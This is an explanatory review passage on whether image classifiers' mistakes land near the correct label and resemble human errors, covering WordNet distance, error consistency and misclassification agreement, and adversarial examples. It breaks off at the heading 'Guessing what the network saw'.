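The range of models probably explains part of the disagreement. ResNet-50, a standard network of the 2010s, had a top-1 accuracy of 76%, below the point where the decline found by Peychev and colleagues speeds up. Many of the networks that Bertinetto and colleagues compared were probably in the same accuracy range, where any improvement would have been slow and hard to distinguish from noise in the labels.

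*LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) provides some further evidence that the severity of errors varies between models. It compared ordinary image classifiers with models trained on pictures and their captions. Accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to how well such a mixed group performs on unfamiliar kinds of images, but the WordNet distance between the models' ImageNet predictions and the correct labels correlated strongly with that performance. Distance must therefore contain some information that accuracy does not.

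It seems more likely than not that image classifiers' real errors have moved closer to the right label as accuracy has risen. The improvement is probably smaller than Peychev and colleagues' curve suggests, and it has not eliminated absurd errors. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models made major mistakes. Most older networks got between 10 and 25 of them right, and the best newer model they tested got 42. The researchers found no statistical evidence that stronger models fix major errors first.

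### Why wrong answers land near the target

It is a little surprising that networks make near errors at all, because the standard training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If a network gives "tabby" 20% for a picture of a tabby, the loss is the same whether the other 80% goes to "Persian cat" or to "teapot".

The likely reason is that similar things look similar. A network identifies a tabby from features such as fur, whiskers and ears, which a Persian cat also has, so whatever raises the score of one tends to raise the score of the other. Bertinetto and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained networks to prefer near errors on a tree whose classes they had shuffled at random. These networks did much worse at keeping errors near on the shuffled tree than ordinary networks did on the real tree, which suggests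 that it is hard to teach a network to treat classes as close when they look different.

The order of learning also helps. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out exactly how a very simple network learns categories. The network has two layers of weights, only adds and multiplies, and learns to list a thing's properties when given its name. In one example, the things are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the properties include moving, flying and having petals.

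Saxe and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split the pattern of which things have which properties into separate distinctions. One distinction separates animals from plants, another birds from fish, and another trees from flowers. Each has a strength *s*, and distinctions that explain more of the data have a larger *s*. The distinction between animals and plants is stronger than the one between birds and fish because it applies to all four things rather than two.

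Let *a* be how much of a distinction the network has learned, from almost nothing up to *s*. Their solution is equivalent to the equation

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a constant set by the learning rate and the number of examples. Learning is slow at first because the signal has to pass through two layers that are both still weak. It then speeds up, and levels off as *a* approaches *s*. If *a* starts at a small value ε, the time needed to learn the distinction is approximately

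t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s. With ε = 0.001, a distinction of strength 4 takes about 2.1τ to learn and one of strength 1 takes about 6.9τ. In a network with only one layer, the learning time is τ ln(s/ε), which gives 8.3τ and 6.9τ for the same two distinctions. The order from broad to fine comes from depth, since a one-layer network learns all the distinctions at about the same time.

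Between those two times, the deeper network can tell an animal from a plant but not a bird from a fish, and its errors stay within the right broad category. It may even predict that a salmon can fly, because it has learned that salmon and canaries belong together but not yet what separates them. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones. Children also generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

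If large image classifiers learn in the same order, more training should remove far errors first and leave nearer ones. Peychev and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. At a given accuracy, models trained on more data had a larger share of errors that were fine-grained. The researchers suggest that these models get the broad category right even on hard photographs but get the details wrong.

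The theory, however, describes a single simple network during training, on data that form a neat hierarchy, whereas the studies of severity compare finished networks. It also assumes that the input always identifies the object, which a photograph may not do. Some far errors come directly from the training data. When Vasudevan and colleagues investigated a picture that their network had wrongly labelled "dishwasher", they found that eight of the ten most similar training photographs showed a clutter of dishes with no dishwasher in view. The network seems to have learned the association from its examples, and the order of learning would not remove it.

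### People labelling the same photographs

A handful of people have also taken the ImageNet test. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) compared human annotators with GoogLeNet, a leading network at the time. The main annotator labelled 1,500 photographs with the help of 13 example pictures for each class. The annotator and GoogLeNet each had five guesses per photograph, and the annotator missed the label 5.1% of the time. A few months later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a network that missed 4.94%. It also noted that machines still made obvious errors on cases that are trivial for people.

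Russakovsky and colleagues also sorted the errors by cause. Fine-grained distinctions accounted for 37% of the human errors but only 7% of GoogLeNet's. Two other types of error, which made up about 21% and 6% of the network's mistakes, did not appear among the human errors in the sample. The person sometimes missed a class because they did not know it was on the list, which cannot happen to a network trained on all 1,000 classes.

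These percentages suggest that the human errors were closer to the right labels, but the five guesses complicate the comparison. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a network that recognises a turtle can be sure to include the right class by naming all five. Allowing five guesses therefore removes many near errors from the count and favours familiarity with the list of classes. The network's 7% would probably have been higher with a single guess.

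In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues ran a more careful comparison, allowing one guess per photograph and accepting any valid label. Five of the researchers trained for the task, with special practice on dogs, monkeys and insects, and wrote a roughly 400-page guide to the classes. Each then labelled 2,000 photographs. The median time was 26 seconds per photograph, but some took up to 40 minutes.

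All five people got the same ten photographs wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models in the study got the same 27 photographs wrong, and 19 of these showed objects, including a cup and a nail. When the researchers left out photographs of living things, human accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points, while the best model's fell by 0.5.

The difference persisted in newer models. Vasudevan and colleagues rescored the best human labeller on 1,000 of these photographs, using their corrected labels. The person got 95.4% of the living things and 99.0% of the objects right, compared with 98.4% and 98.8% for the model Greedy Soups. The person made about 25 errors, 19 of them on living things, and the model made about 14, split almost equally between living things and objects.

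This affects distance because errors on living things are usually close to the correct label. ImageNet has 118 classes of dog, and a trained person who mislabels a dog almost certainly names another breed. For models, Peychev and colleagues found that confusion between similar classes explained up to 88% of errors on living things but at most 50% of errors on artefacts. The best human labeller's errors were therefore probably closer on average than the model's, even though there were more of them. This is an inference from the kinds of object mislabelled, and it rests on a few dozen photographs and people who had studied the classes for weeks.

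None of these studies measured human and model errors on the same tree. Vasudevan and colleagues came closest, but they calculated WordNet distances only for the model's errors and rescored the human labels only for accuracy. Anyone with the individual answers from Shankar and colleagues' study could easily make the comparison, since the people and the models chose from the same 1,000 classes.

### Descriptions of whole scenes

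Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, put people and models on one scale, using embedding similarity rather than distance in a tree. They compared nine models that describe pictures in words, from a 2017 captioning system to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 from 2025, on 200 images. Half were everyday photographs from a standard collection, and half were film stills of complicated social situations.

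Twenty people described each image, and another group voted on which description fitted best. The researchers used the winning description as the target and measured the cosine similarity between its embedding and those of the models' descriptions. They also compared the target with the four highest-ranked and four lowest-ranked of the remaining human descriptions in the same way.

The four older models did about as well as the lowest-ranked people on everyday photographs, but significantly worse on the film stills. For a picture of a laughing nurse giving a boy an injection, the 2017 system's description included a boy in a baseball hat and a man, but not the injection. The five newer models came close to the highest-ranked people on both sets, and on 100 other images that had never been online and so were unlikely to be in their training data.

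Murlidaran and Eckstein also looked for five types of error in the models' descriptions. The table gives the average similarity to the target for descriptions with each type of error. Those with no error averaged 0.71.

| Error type | What went wrong | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The description mentioned an object that was not there | 0.381 |
| Detection | The model did not notice a relevant object | 0.405 |
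| Recognition | The model noticed an object but misidentified it | 0.411 |
| Scene understanding | The model recognised a relevant object but left it out | 0.467 |
| Spatial dependence | The model relied on different parts of the image from people | 0.560 |

Adding an object that wasn't in the picture moved a description farthest from the target. Spatial dependence had the smallest effect and was the only error type that remained common in the newer models. It is arguably not an error, since a model can look at a different part of a picture and still describe the picture correctly.

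The scale has the weaknesses of all embedding distances. A description with no error still scored only 0.71, so differences in wording and emphasis account for much of the distance. The measure agreed with individual human raters better than the raters agreed with one another, but that check covered only three of the older models, whose mistakes were often large.

The comparison with people also covers whole descriptions, including correct ones. Murlidaran and Eckstein did not sort the human descriptions by error type, so their results don't show whether human errors are closer to the target than model errors. The averages in the table combine all nine models, and most of the errors came from the older ones. The newer models made so few errors that it is hard to tell whether their errors are any closer to the target.

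## Whether models and people fail on the same images

The trained labellers who took the ImageNet test failed mostly on dogs, while models also failed on cups and nails. This suggests that people and models find different photographs hard, but totals by category don't show which photographs each got wrong. Two systems that each mislabel ten dogs may have missed the same ten or ten different ones. Researchers use a measure called error consistency to compare systems photograph by photograph.

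### Calculating error consistency

Suppose a person and a model label the same 100 photographs. The person gets 80 right and the model gets 90 right. Both are right on 75 photographs and both are wrong on 5, so their results match on 80 of the 100, an observed agreement of 0.80.

That number is hard to interpret alone, because accurate systems agree on most trials anyway. Two systems that are each 95% accurate have the same result on at least 90% of trials, even if they never fail together. The next step is therefore to work out how often the two would agree if their errors were unrelated. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂,

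expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The first term is the chance that both are right and the second is the chance that both are wrong. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, expected agreement is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the room left above chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, kappa is 0.06/0.26, or 0.23. Kappa is 0 when the two systems fail together as often as expected by chance, 1 when they always fail together, and negative when they fail together less often than expected by chance.

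The person and the model in the example cannot reach a kappa of 1, because the person makes 20 errors and the model makes only 10. Even if the model failed only on photographs that the person also got wrong, they would agree on 90 of the 100, and kappa would be 0.16/0.26, or 0.62. The observed 0.23 is a little over a third of that maximum.

Because kappa ignores which wrong answer each system gave, a low value is compatible with any mix of near misses and far errors.

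Systems that use the same strategy should fail on the same inputs, but a high kappa does not prove that two systems share a strategy. *Beyond accuracy* points out that two sorting algorithms can produce identical output by different steps.

### Convolutional networks in 2020

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. These networks scan an image with small filters and were the standard design of the 2010s. On ordinary photographs, both people and networks were right about 96% of the time, which left few errors to compare, so the researchers mainly used altered images, including silhouettes, line drawings and *cue-conflict* images. A cue-conflict image has the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

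Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The researchers converted the networks' 1,000 classes to the same 16, so a network that mistakes one breed of dog for another is still marked correct. The comparison therefore leaves out the errors closest to the right answer and counts only confusions between broad categories.

On cue-conflict images, the average kappas were as follows.

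| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (2012) and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S is a network with feedback connections, which its designers modelled on the primate visual system. At the time, it was the leading model on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain. Yet its errors matched those of ResNet-50, which has no feedback connections, far better than they matched any person's. The errors of the two least similar people also matched each other better than any person's errors matched those of CORnet-S.

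More accurate networks did not generally make more humanlike errors. On silhouettes, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were more consistent with people, and accuracy explained about 25% of the variation in kappa. On cue-conflict images and line drawings, accuracy explained almost none of the variation. On ordinary photographs, the more accurate networks were significantly less consistent with people, although that result is based on two observers and very few errors.

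These results cover networks from 2012 to about 2019, trained on at most 1.3 million images. Later models have been trained on hundreds or thousands of times as many.

### Training on more images

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). They collected 85,120 trials from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, and tested 52 models trained on 1 million to about 1 billion images. Besides convolutional networks, the models included vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another.

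On five image sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), a model's accuracy predicted its consistency with people almost perfectly, and training on more data improved both. On sketches, a few models with very large training sets were the first to be more consistent with people than with standard networks. On the other twelve sets, which included noisy, low-contrast and rotated images, the gap between models and people remained large, and more accurate models were no more consistent with people.

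CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images with their captions, came closest to people overall. The amount of data can't be the whole reason, because Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate than people but had low error consistency with them. Training a standard network on labels from CLIP, to test whether better labels explained CLIP's success, did not make the network more robust to altered images.

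Some of the improvement may come from training on images with distortions like those in the test, since large collections of web images contain many blurred, noisy and greyscale pictures. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP's training data was unlikely to include many cue-conflict images but likely to include low-contrast ones.

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that a transformer of that size set a record for humanlike *shape bias*, the tendency to go by an object's shape when shape and texture conflict. But a more humanlike shape bias doesn't guarantee more humanlike errors. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), extra training on altered images increased the shape bias of both a ResNet and a vision transformer. The ResNet's errors became significantly less consistent with people's, while the transformer's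 consistency did not change significantly.

### When models are more accurate than people

The way kappa is calculated may explain the split between the five sets and the twelve. People were more accurate on the five, and the models were more accurate on the twelve. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa can't be high when two systems differ greatly in accuracy. The table shows the highest kappa a model can reach with a person who is right 80% of the time.

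| Model's accuracy | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.62 |
| 98% | 0.15 |

The ceiling on kappa rises as a model approaches human accuracy from below, then falls once the model overtakes people. This could produce at least part of the pattern that Geirhos and colleagues found, even if models of all sizes were equally humanlike in other respects. The silhouette result from 2020 may have the same cause, since people averaged 75% on silhouettes and the networks 54%.

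The effect can make a better model look less humanlike. Suppose a model gets 2 of every 100 trials wrong, and the person gets those same 2 wrong. The model never fails where the person succeeds, but its kappa with the person is only 0.15. A model that is 80% accurate and shares just half of its errors with the person has a kappa of 0.38. A perfect model has a kappa of exactly 0 with anyone who makes mistakes.

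Klein and colleagues also give kappa a more intuitive meaning. Suppose that the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on a share *c* of trials, and on the rest is right or wrong independently. If the two are equally accurate and their expected agreement is *e*, they agree on all the copied trials and on a share *e* of the others, so

κ = (c + (1 − c)e − e) / (1 − e) = c

Kappa is then the probability of copying. If any two people in the cue-conflict experiment were about equally accurate, their kappa of 0.331 means they behaved as if one copied the other on a third of the trials and otherwise failed independently.

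When accuracies differ, the formula needs a correction:

κ = c × (1 − expected agreement of two such people) / (1 − expected agreement of person and model)

In the first example, with a person at 80% and a model at 90%, the correction is 0.32/0.26, and a kappa of 0.23 corresponds to copying on about 19% of trials. The correction disappears when the person is right on exactly half the trials, so Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right half the time. Kappa then equals the copying probability for every model, which makes it easier to interpret, but the ceiling remains. A model that is right on 90% of such images can't have copied much from the person, and its kappa can't exceed 0.2.

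Klein and colleagues also point out that kappa estimates are noisy. Most earlier studies reported kappa without a confidence interval, the range that probably contains the true value. Klein and colleagues estimated these intervals by resampling the trials many times and recalculating kappa each time. With 400 trials, the interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and models in the 2021 study. Kappa estimates also tend to be too low when there are few trials and accuracy is close to 0% or 100%.

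They then reanalysed the 2021 data. People were still more consistent with each other than models were with people, so the main finding held. But each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so most of the differences between individual models could be due to chance. On Brain-Score, which uses the same human data, a CLIP model again came first, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

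Even the gap between people and models is probably somewhat exaggerated. People differ less from one another in accuracy than from models, so the ceiling on kappa is higher for two people than for a person and a model. Klein and colleagues advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per person or model, with accuracies of around 75% and no higher than 90%, to avoid some of these problems.

### Distortions that web images don't contain

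Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions for *LAION-C* that are too odd to be common on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small photographs, and another covers most of it with scraps of other pictures, called stickers. Nineteen people each classified 600 distorted images, again into 16 categories. They had two and a half seconds to look at each image, which is a fairer test of human ability than a fifth of a second.

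The best of the 58 vision models averaged 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person. ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. Among general-purpose models that accept images, GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Kappa between vision models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 (the paper's main text gives 0 to 0.4). Li and colleagues judged this range to be about the same as in 2021, and concluded that models had become more accurate but not more humanlike.

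They attribute this to the best models using information that people don't. At the strongest setting, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, but some models still name it correctly, probably by using what remains of the background.

The kappas are weak evidence for that explanation, though it is plausible. Each image went to only one person, so a kappa between people can't be calculated for comparison. The best model was also well above average human accuracy and ResNet-50 well below it, which limited how high their kappas with people could be. A rough calculation from the average accuracies puts the highest possible kappa at about 0.60 for the best model and 0.44 for ResNet-50.

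The two studies also appear to have calculated kappa differently. Geirhos and colleagues calculated it separately for each strength of distortion and then averaged the results, whereas Li and colleagues seem to have compared each model with all the human responses together. Pooling easy and hard images raises kappa, because both models and people fail more often on the heavily distorted ones. The agreement between models and people may therefore have risen or fallen between the studies, even though the ranges are similar.

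The effect of scale on error consistency (kappa) is still uncertain. Training on far more data has made models' failures more like people's on sketches, silhouettes and similar images, where models used to do worse than people. Kappa has not risen on images where models already do better than people, but it had little room to rise there. None of these studies reports error consistency for a current multimodal chatbot.

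### Agreement between vision models

Models agree with one another much more clearly than they agree with people. In the 2020 study, the most consistent pair was DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, with a kappa of 0.793 on line drawings, despite having 121 and 18 layers respectively. Two networks were typically more consistent with each other than two people were, even though people were more accurate. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found the same on sketches for networks with quite different designs and training methods, including some trained without labels.

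They suspect that different networks fail on the same images because they share training data. A collection of photographs contains *shortcuts*, features that happen to go with a category, such as grass with cows. Any sufficiently flexible network trained on it will learn the same shortcuts and fail on the same images when those shortcuts indicate the wrong category. If so, a network's errors should depend more on its training data than on its design.

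Two further comparisons supported this. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was much more consistent with VGG-16, an older design also trained on ImageNet, than with another ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet with altered textures. ResNet-50 was also much more consistent with a vision transformer, which is very flexible, than with BagNet-9, a network that can only use tiny patches of the image.

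Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They compared three sets of human labels, which were 82–83% accurate, with thirteen models trained on such labels, which were 84.5–90% accurate. When two models were both wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer. Two people who were both wrong did so less often, and a person and a model did so least often. Training the models on different people's labels, or using different network designs, did not change the overall pattern.

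Liu and colleagues also ranked the photographs by how confident a model was about each one. The model's accuracy rose steeply with its confidence, but human accuracy hardly changed. People were less accurate than the models overall, but more accurate on the photographs where the models were least confident. When the researchers instead ranked difficulty by how long people took or how much they disagreed, both people and models did worse on the harder photographs. Models therefore usually struggle with the photographs that people find hard, but also with many that people find easy.

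Careless labelling may explain some of the difference. The people were only about 82% accurate at sorting photographs into categories such as cat and truck, and careless errors would be spread roughly at random across the photographs. This would reduce people's agreement with models and with one another.

### Whether they give the same wrong answer

Misclassification agreement deals with the errors that error consistency treats as identical. Xu and colleagues calculate it from only those trials on which both systems are wrong:

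MA = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of these trials on which the two systems gave the same wrong answer. To calculate the chance level, pₑ, one multiplies the share of the first system's wrong answers that name a given category by the corresponding share for the second system, then adds up the products for all categories.

Suppose a person and a model are both wrong on 20 photographs. Each answers "dog" 10 times and "cat" 10 times, and they give the same answer on 14. Then the observed agreement pₒ is 14/20 = 0.7, the agreement expected by chance pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the misclassification agreement is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

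This measure does not include distances either, but it limits how much the distances of the two systems' errors can differ, because two systems that give the same wrong answer are equally far from the target on that trial. High agreement between a model and people would therefore mean that the model's errors are about as near the target as human errors, at least on the photographs where both fail. Low agreement would not show whose errors are nearer, because a different wrong answer could be nearer or farther.

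Xu and colleagues applied both measures to 14 of the 17 image sets from 2021. Some pairs of systems had high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, meaning they failed on the same images but gave different wrong answers. This happened mostly on heavily distorted images where both systems did badly. Other pairs, mostly accurate ones, rarely failed on the same images but tended to give the same wrong answer when they did. Overall, two models were the most similar, followed by two people, then a person and a model.

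When two people both misclassified an image, they often chose different wrong answers. On one set of images in the style of paintings, misclassification agreement was much lower between people than between most models. Because human errors don't follow a single pattern that a model could match, a model's score for agreement with people needs to be compared with another person's score.

### The 2026 comparison by difficulty

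Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used both measures and made that comparison with people. They also objected to averaging over distortions of very different strength. A small amount of blur and a small amount of noise may not make an image equally hard to recognise. There is also no reason to expect anyone's errors to match on an unrecognisable image.

They therefore measured each distortion by how much it reduced human accuracy. They first converted accuracies to *logits*, the logarithm of the odds of being right, because accuracies near 100% are squeezed together. They then took the average logit on distorted images, subtracted the average on undistorted images, and divided by the standard deviation on undistorted images. For example, if people average 90% on undistorted images (a logit of 2.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3), a distortion that reduces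 them to 70% (a logit of 0.85) scores −4.5.

The researchers did this for 65 combinations of distortion and strength, with four people on each. A statistical clustering model sorted the scores into four groups. In the easiest group, people did about as well as on normal images. In the hardest, they did no better than chance, so the researchers left it out of the comparison with models. They call the two groups in between "near" and "far" out-of-distribution. These terms describe the images, not the errors, so "moderately distorted" and "heavily distorted" are clearer names here.

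On moderately distorted images, people tended to fail on the same images and often gave the same wrong answer. Xu, Dickens and colleagues suggest that a moderate distortion hides the true category but leaves cues that suggest a particular wrong one. On heavily distorted images, people agreed less, and their agreement on the wrong answer fell faster than their agreement on which images were hard. The pattern of human errors depended more on how hard an image was to recognise than on the type of distortion.

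The study tested 31 models from three families: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. Each model's score was the average of its error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, divided by the same average between people. A score of 1 would mean that the model's errors resembled a person's as much as another person's did.

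| Images | Order of resemblance to people |
|---|---|
| Moderately distorted | Vision-language models and convolutional networks, then vision transformers |
| Heavily distorted | Vision-language models and vision transformers, then convolutional networks |

No model came close to the human level overall, and vision-language models were the only family near the top in both groups of images. Vision transformers resembled people least on moderately distorted images, although they were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on clear ones. On heavily blurred or noisy images, convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. The researchers suggest that these networks depend on fine texture, which the distortions destroy.

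How closely the models' errors matched people's also depended on the type of distortion. When the researchers greatly reduced the contrast, people and models agreed fairly well on which images were hard but gave different wrong answers. When they evened out the strength of coarse and fine detail, all three model families often gave the same wrong answers as people.

These rankings don't show that a model's design causes the difference, because design and training data varied together. The convolutional networks and most of the transformers were trained on ImageNet, while the vision-language models were trained on much larger collections of captioned images. The vision-language models were also versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are several years old. Sorting images by human accuracy doesn't correct for how accurate each model is, so the highest error consistency possible still differs between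 models.

On moderately distorted images, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement, meaning that when a model and a person both failed, they gave the same wrong answer nearly as often as two people would. This result is the most relevant to error distance, because it implies that the models' errors on those images were probably about as near to the target as human errors. It doesn't extend to images that only the model gets wrong, which have no human error for comparison and on which a far error would most surprise a person. Geirhos and colleagues have published the human responses and the code for testing models on the same images, so researchers could measure the distance of those errors directly on a category tree.

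## What adversarial examples show about the distance of errors

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. The errors can be very far from the intended output. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) shows a photograph of a bear that a network labels "truck" after a change that looks like faint noise. No person would take the altered picture for a truck. But somebody chose "truck" as the wrong label, so the example is weaker evidence than it seems that models make far errors where people make none.

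### How an attack works

A digital photograph is a list of numbers, usually from 0 to 255, giving the red, green and blue intensity of each pixel. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these numbers. An attacker who has a copy of the network can use its *gradient* to calculate which way to change each number to make a given class more probable. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network instead of the image.

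A common method, projected gradient descent, repeats one small step:

new image = clip(image − α × sign(gradient of the loss for class c))

The loss is low when the network gives class c a high probability, so each step, of size α, makes c more likely. If an intensity has moved more than ε from its original value, "clip" puts it back at that limit. With ε = 8, no intensity changes by more than 8 levels out of 255.

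Tiny changes are enough because there are so many of them. Suppose that changing any one of the 150,528 numbers by one level shifts the network's preference for "truck" over "bear" by 0.0001, up or down. If every number changes by one level at random, the shifts mostly cancel and leave a total of about 0.04. If an attacker picks the right direction for each number, the shifts add up to about 15. Real networks are not this simple, but the example shows why random noise can be harmless when noise of the same strength chosen by an attacker is not.

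An *untargeted* attack is meant to cause any wrong answer, and it does this by raising the loss for the correct class until another class scores higher. A *targeted* attack lowers the loss for one wrong class that the attacker picks. Researchers call this the "target class", but "chosen class" is clearer because "target" could also mean the right answer.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced another standard attack, used three ways of picking the class the attack aims for: at random, the easiest wrong class to reach, and the hardest. If the attack always succeeds with random choices on ImageNet, the average distance between the model's errors and the correct class is the same as between two classes picked at random. Every network that the attack defeats would get the same average, however well it had learned which classes are alike. A targeted attack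 therefore measures how far someone can push a model from the correct class, which matters for security, but not how far the model's errors fall from it without an attacker.

### Where the wrong answers land

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied errors whose direction the attacker did not control. They started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly. They altered each photograph to push one network towards a chosen class, then showed the result to the other networks. Adversarial images often fool networks other than the one attacked, which researchers call *transfer*, but they seldom make those networks predict the chosen class. The study examined which wrong classes those networks predicted instead.

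In about 71% of the 289,244 successful cases, the second network's wrong answer was already among its top five guesses for the unaltered photograph. The wrong answers also tended to stay in the same part of the category tree. The last column below gives the share that would do so if wrong answers were spread evenly across the other 999 classes.

| Photograph shows | Classes in group | Wrong answers in the same group | If spread evenly |
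|---|---|---|---|
| A living thing | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% |
| A canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| A bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| A primate | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% |
| A hoofed mammal | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| A feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

Most of these errors are near misses, much like networks' errors on unaltered photographs of animals. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as a successful attack. They found that wrong answers stayed within the correct answer's group less often for artefacts, so the table shows the half of ImageNet where errors fall closer to the correct answer.

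For the second network, the change was probably closer to strong noise than to a precise attack. An attacker with direct access could push an image further, but an untargeted attack that stops at its first success should still usually end at a runner-up, because that class's score starts closest to the top score.

### Patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a faint change to an image can make a network mistake a bear for a truck because the network is responding to real evidence that people can't see.

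They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is *robustly* useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the most damaging small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

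A *non-robust feature* helps predict the label on ordinary inputs, but small, adversarially chosen changes to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps predict the label, so it doesn't favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, computed a small change that made a standard network classify it as a cat, and labelled the altered photograph "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If the small changes were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

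| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine broad ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class always moved to the same new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on either collection. The last row is the most surprising. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that relies on visible features will call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The new networks must have relied heavily on the invisible changes instead.

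The same idea may explain transfer, since networks that learn the same faint patterns can be fooled by the same images. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on this kind of data, and the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial images.

On this account, the altered photograph of the bear also contains evidence for a truck that people cannot see. "Truck" is far from "bear" on any scale based on meaning, but the network used a cue that does occur with trucks in photographs. This resembles the shortcuts that Geirhos and colleagues described, such as using grass to identify a cow, except that people can see the grass.

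Ilyas and colleagues discuss two replies to their work. Gabriel Goh found that when the new labels are random, some visible features leak into them and account for a small part of the accuracy. Leakage can't explain the result in the last row, where the visible features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that don't transfer to other networks and teach a new network nothing useful. The errors these images cause aren't based on any evidence in the image, visible or invisible. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such images exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of network weights.

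*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are less useful than ordinary ones, because a model cannot learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. The relabelling experiment still shows that at least some adversarial changes carry information about the class they imitate.

### Every class within reach

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a geometric reason why even classes with very different meanings are close in pixel space. They generated many images for a given class, each time starting from random noise and following the gradient until a network assigned that class over 90% confidence. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the images varied.

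A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of one class varied in roughly 10 to 20 directions, depending on how this was estimated, while the images that a standard network confidently assigned to that class varied in about 3,060. For CLIP, with full-sized images, the figure was over 135,000 out of 150,528, and it was no lower for a string of random letters than for "a photo of a bedroom".

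A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every point. If an image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, the squared difference between two random values averages 1/6, so the squared distance between two random images averages 3,072/6 = 512. In the researchers' simplified model, the squared distance from a random image to a set that extends in only a few directions is about the same, roughly 500. It falls to about 50 when the set extends in all 3,072 directions. A photograph of a bear is then close to the images that the network classifies as trucks, and equally close to those it classifies as teapots.

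The comparison with people is less certain. It uses photographs to represent everything people would recognise as a cat, but people also recognise cats in cartoons and line drawings, so the full set of images they recognise as cats must be larger. The sampled images also began as noise and probably stayed close to it. If so, the high number of directions and the short distances may be two measurements of the same fact, rather than one explaining the other.

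### Guessing what the network saw

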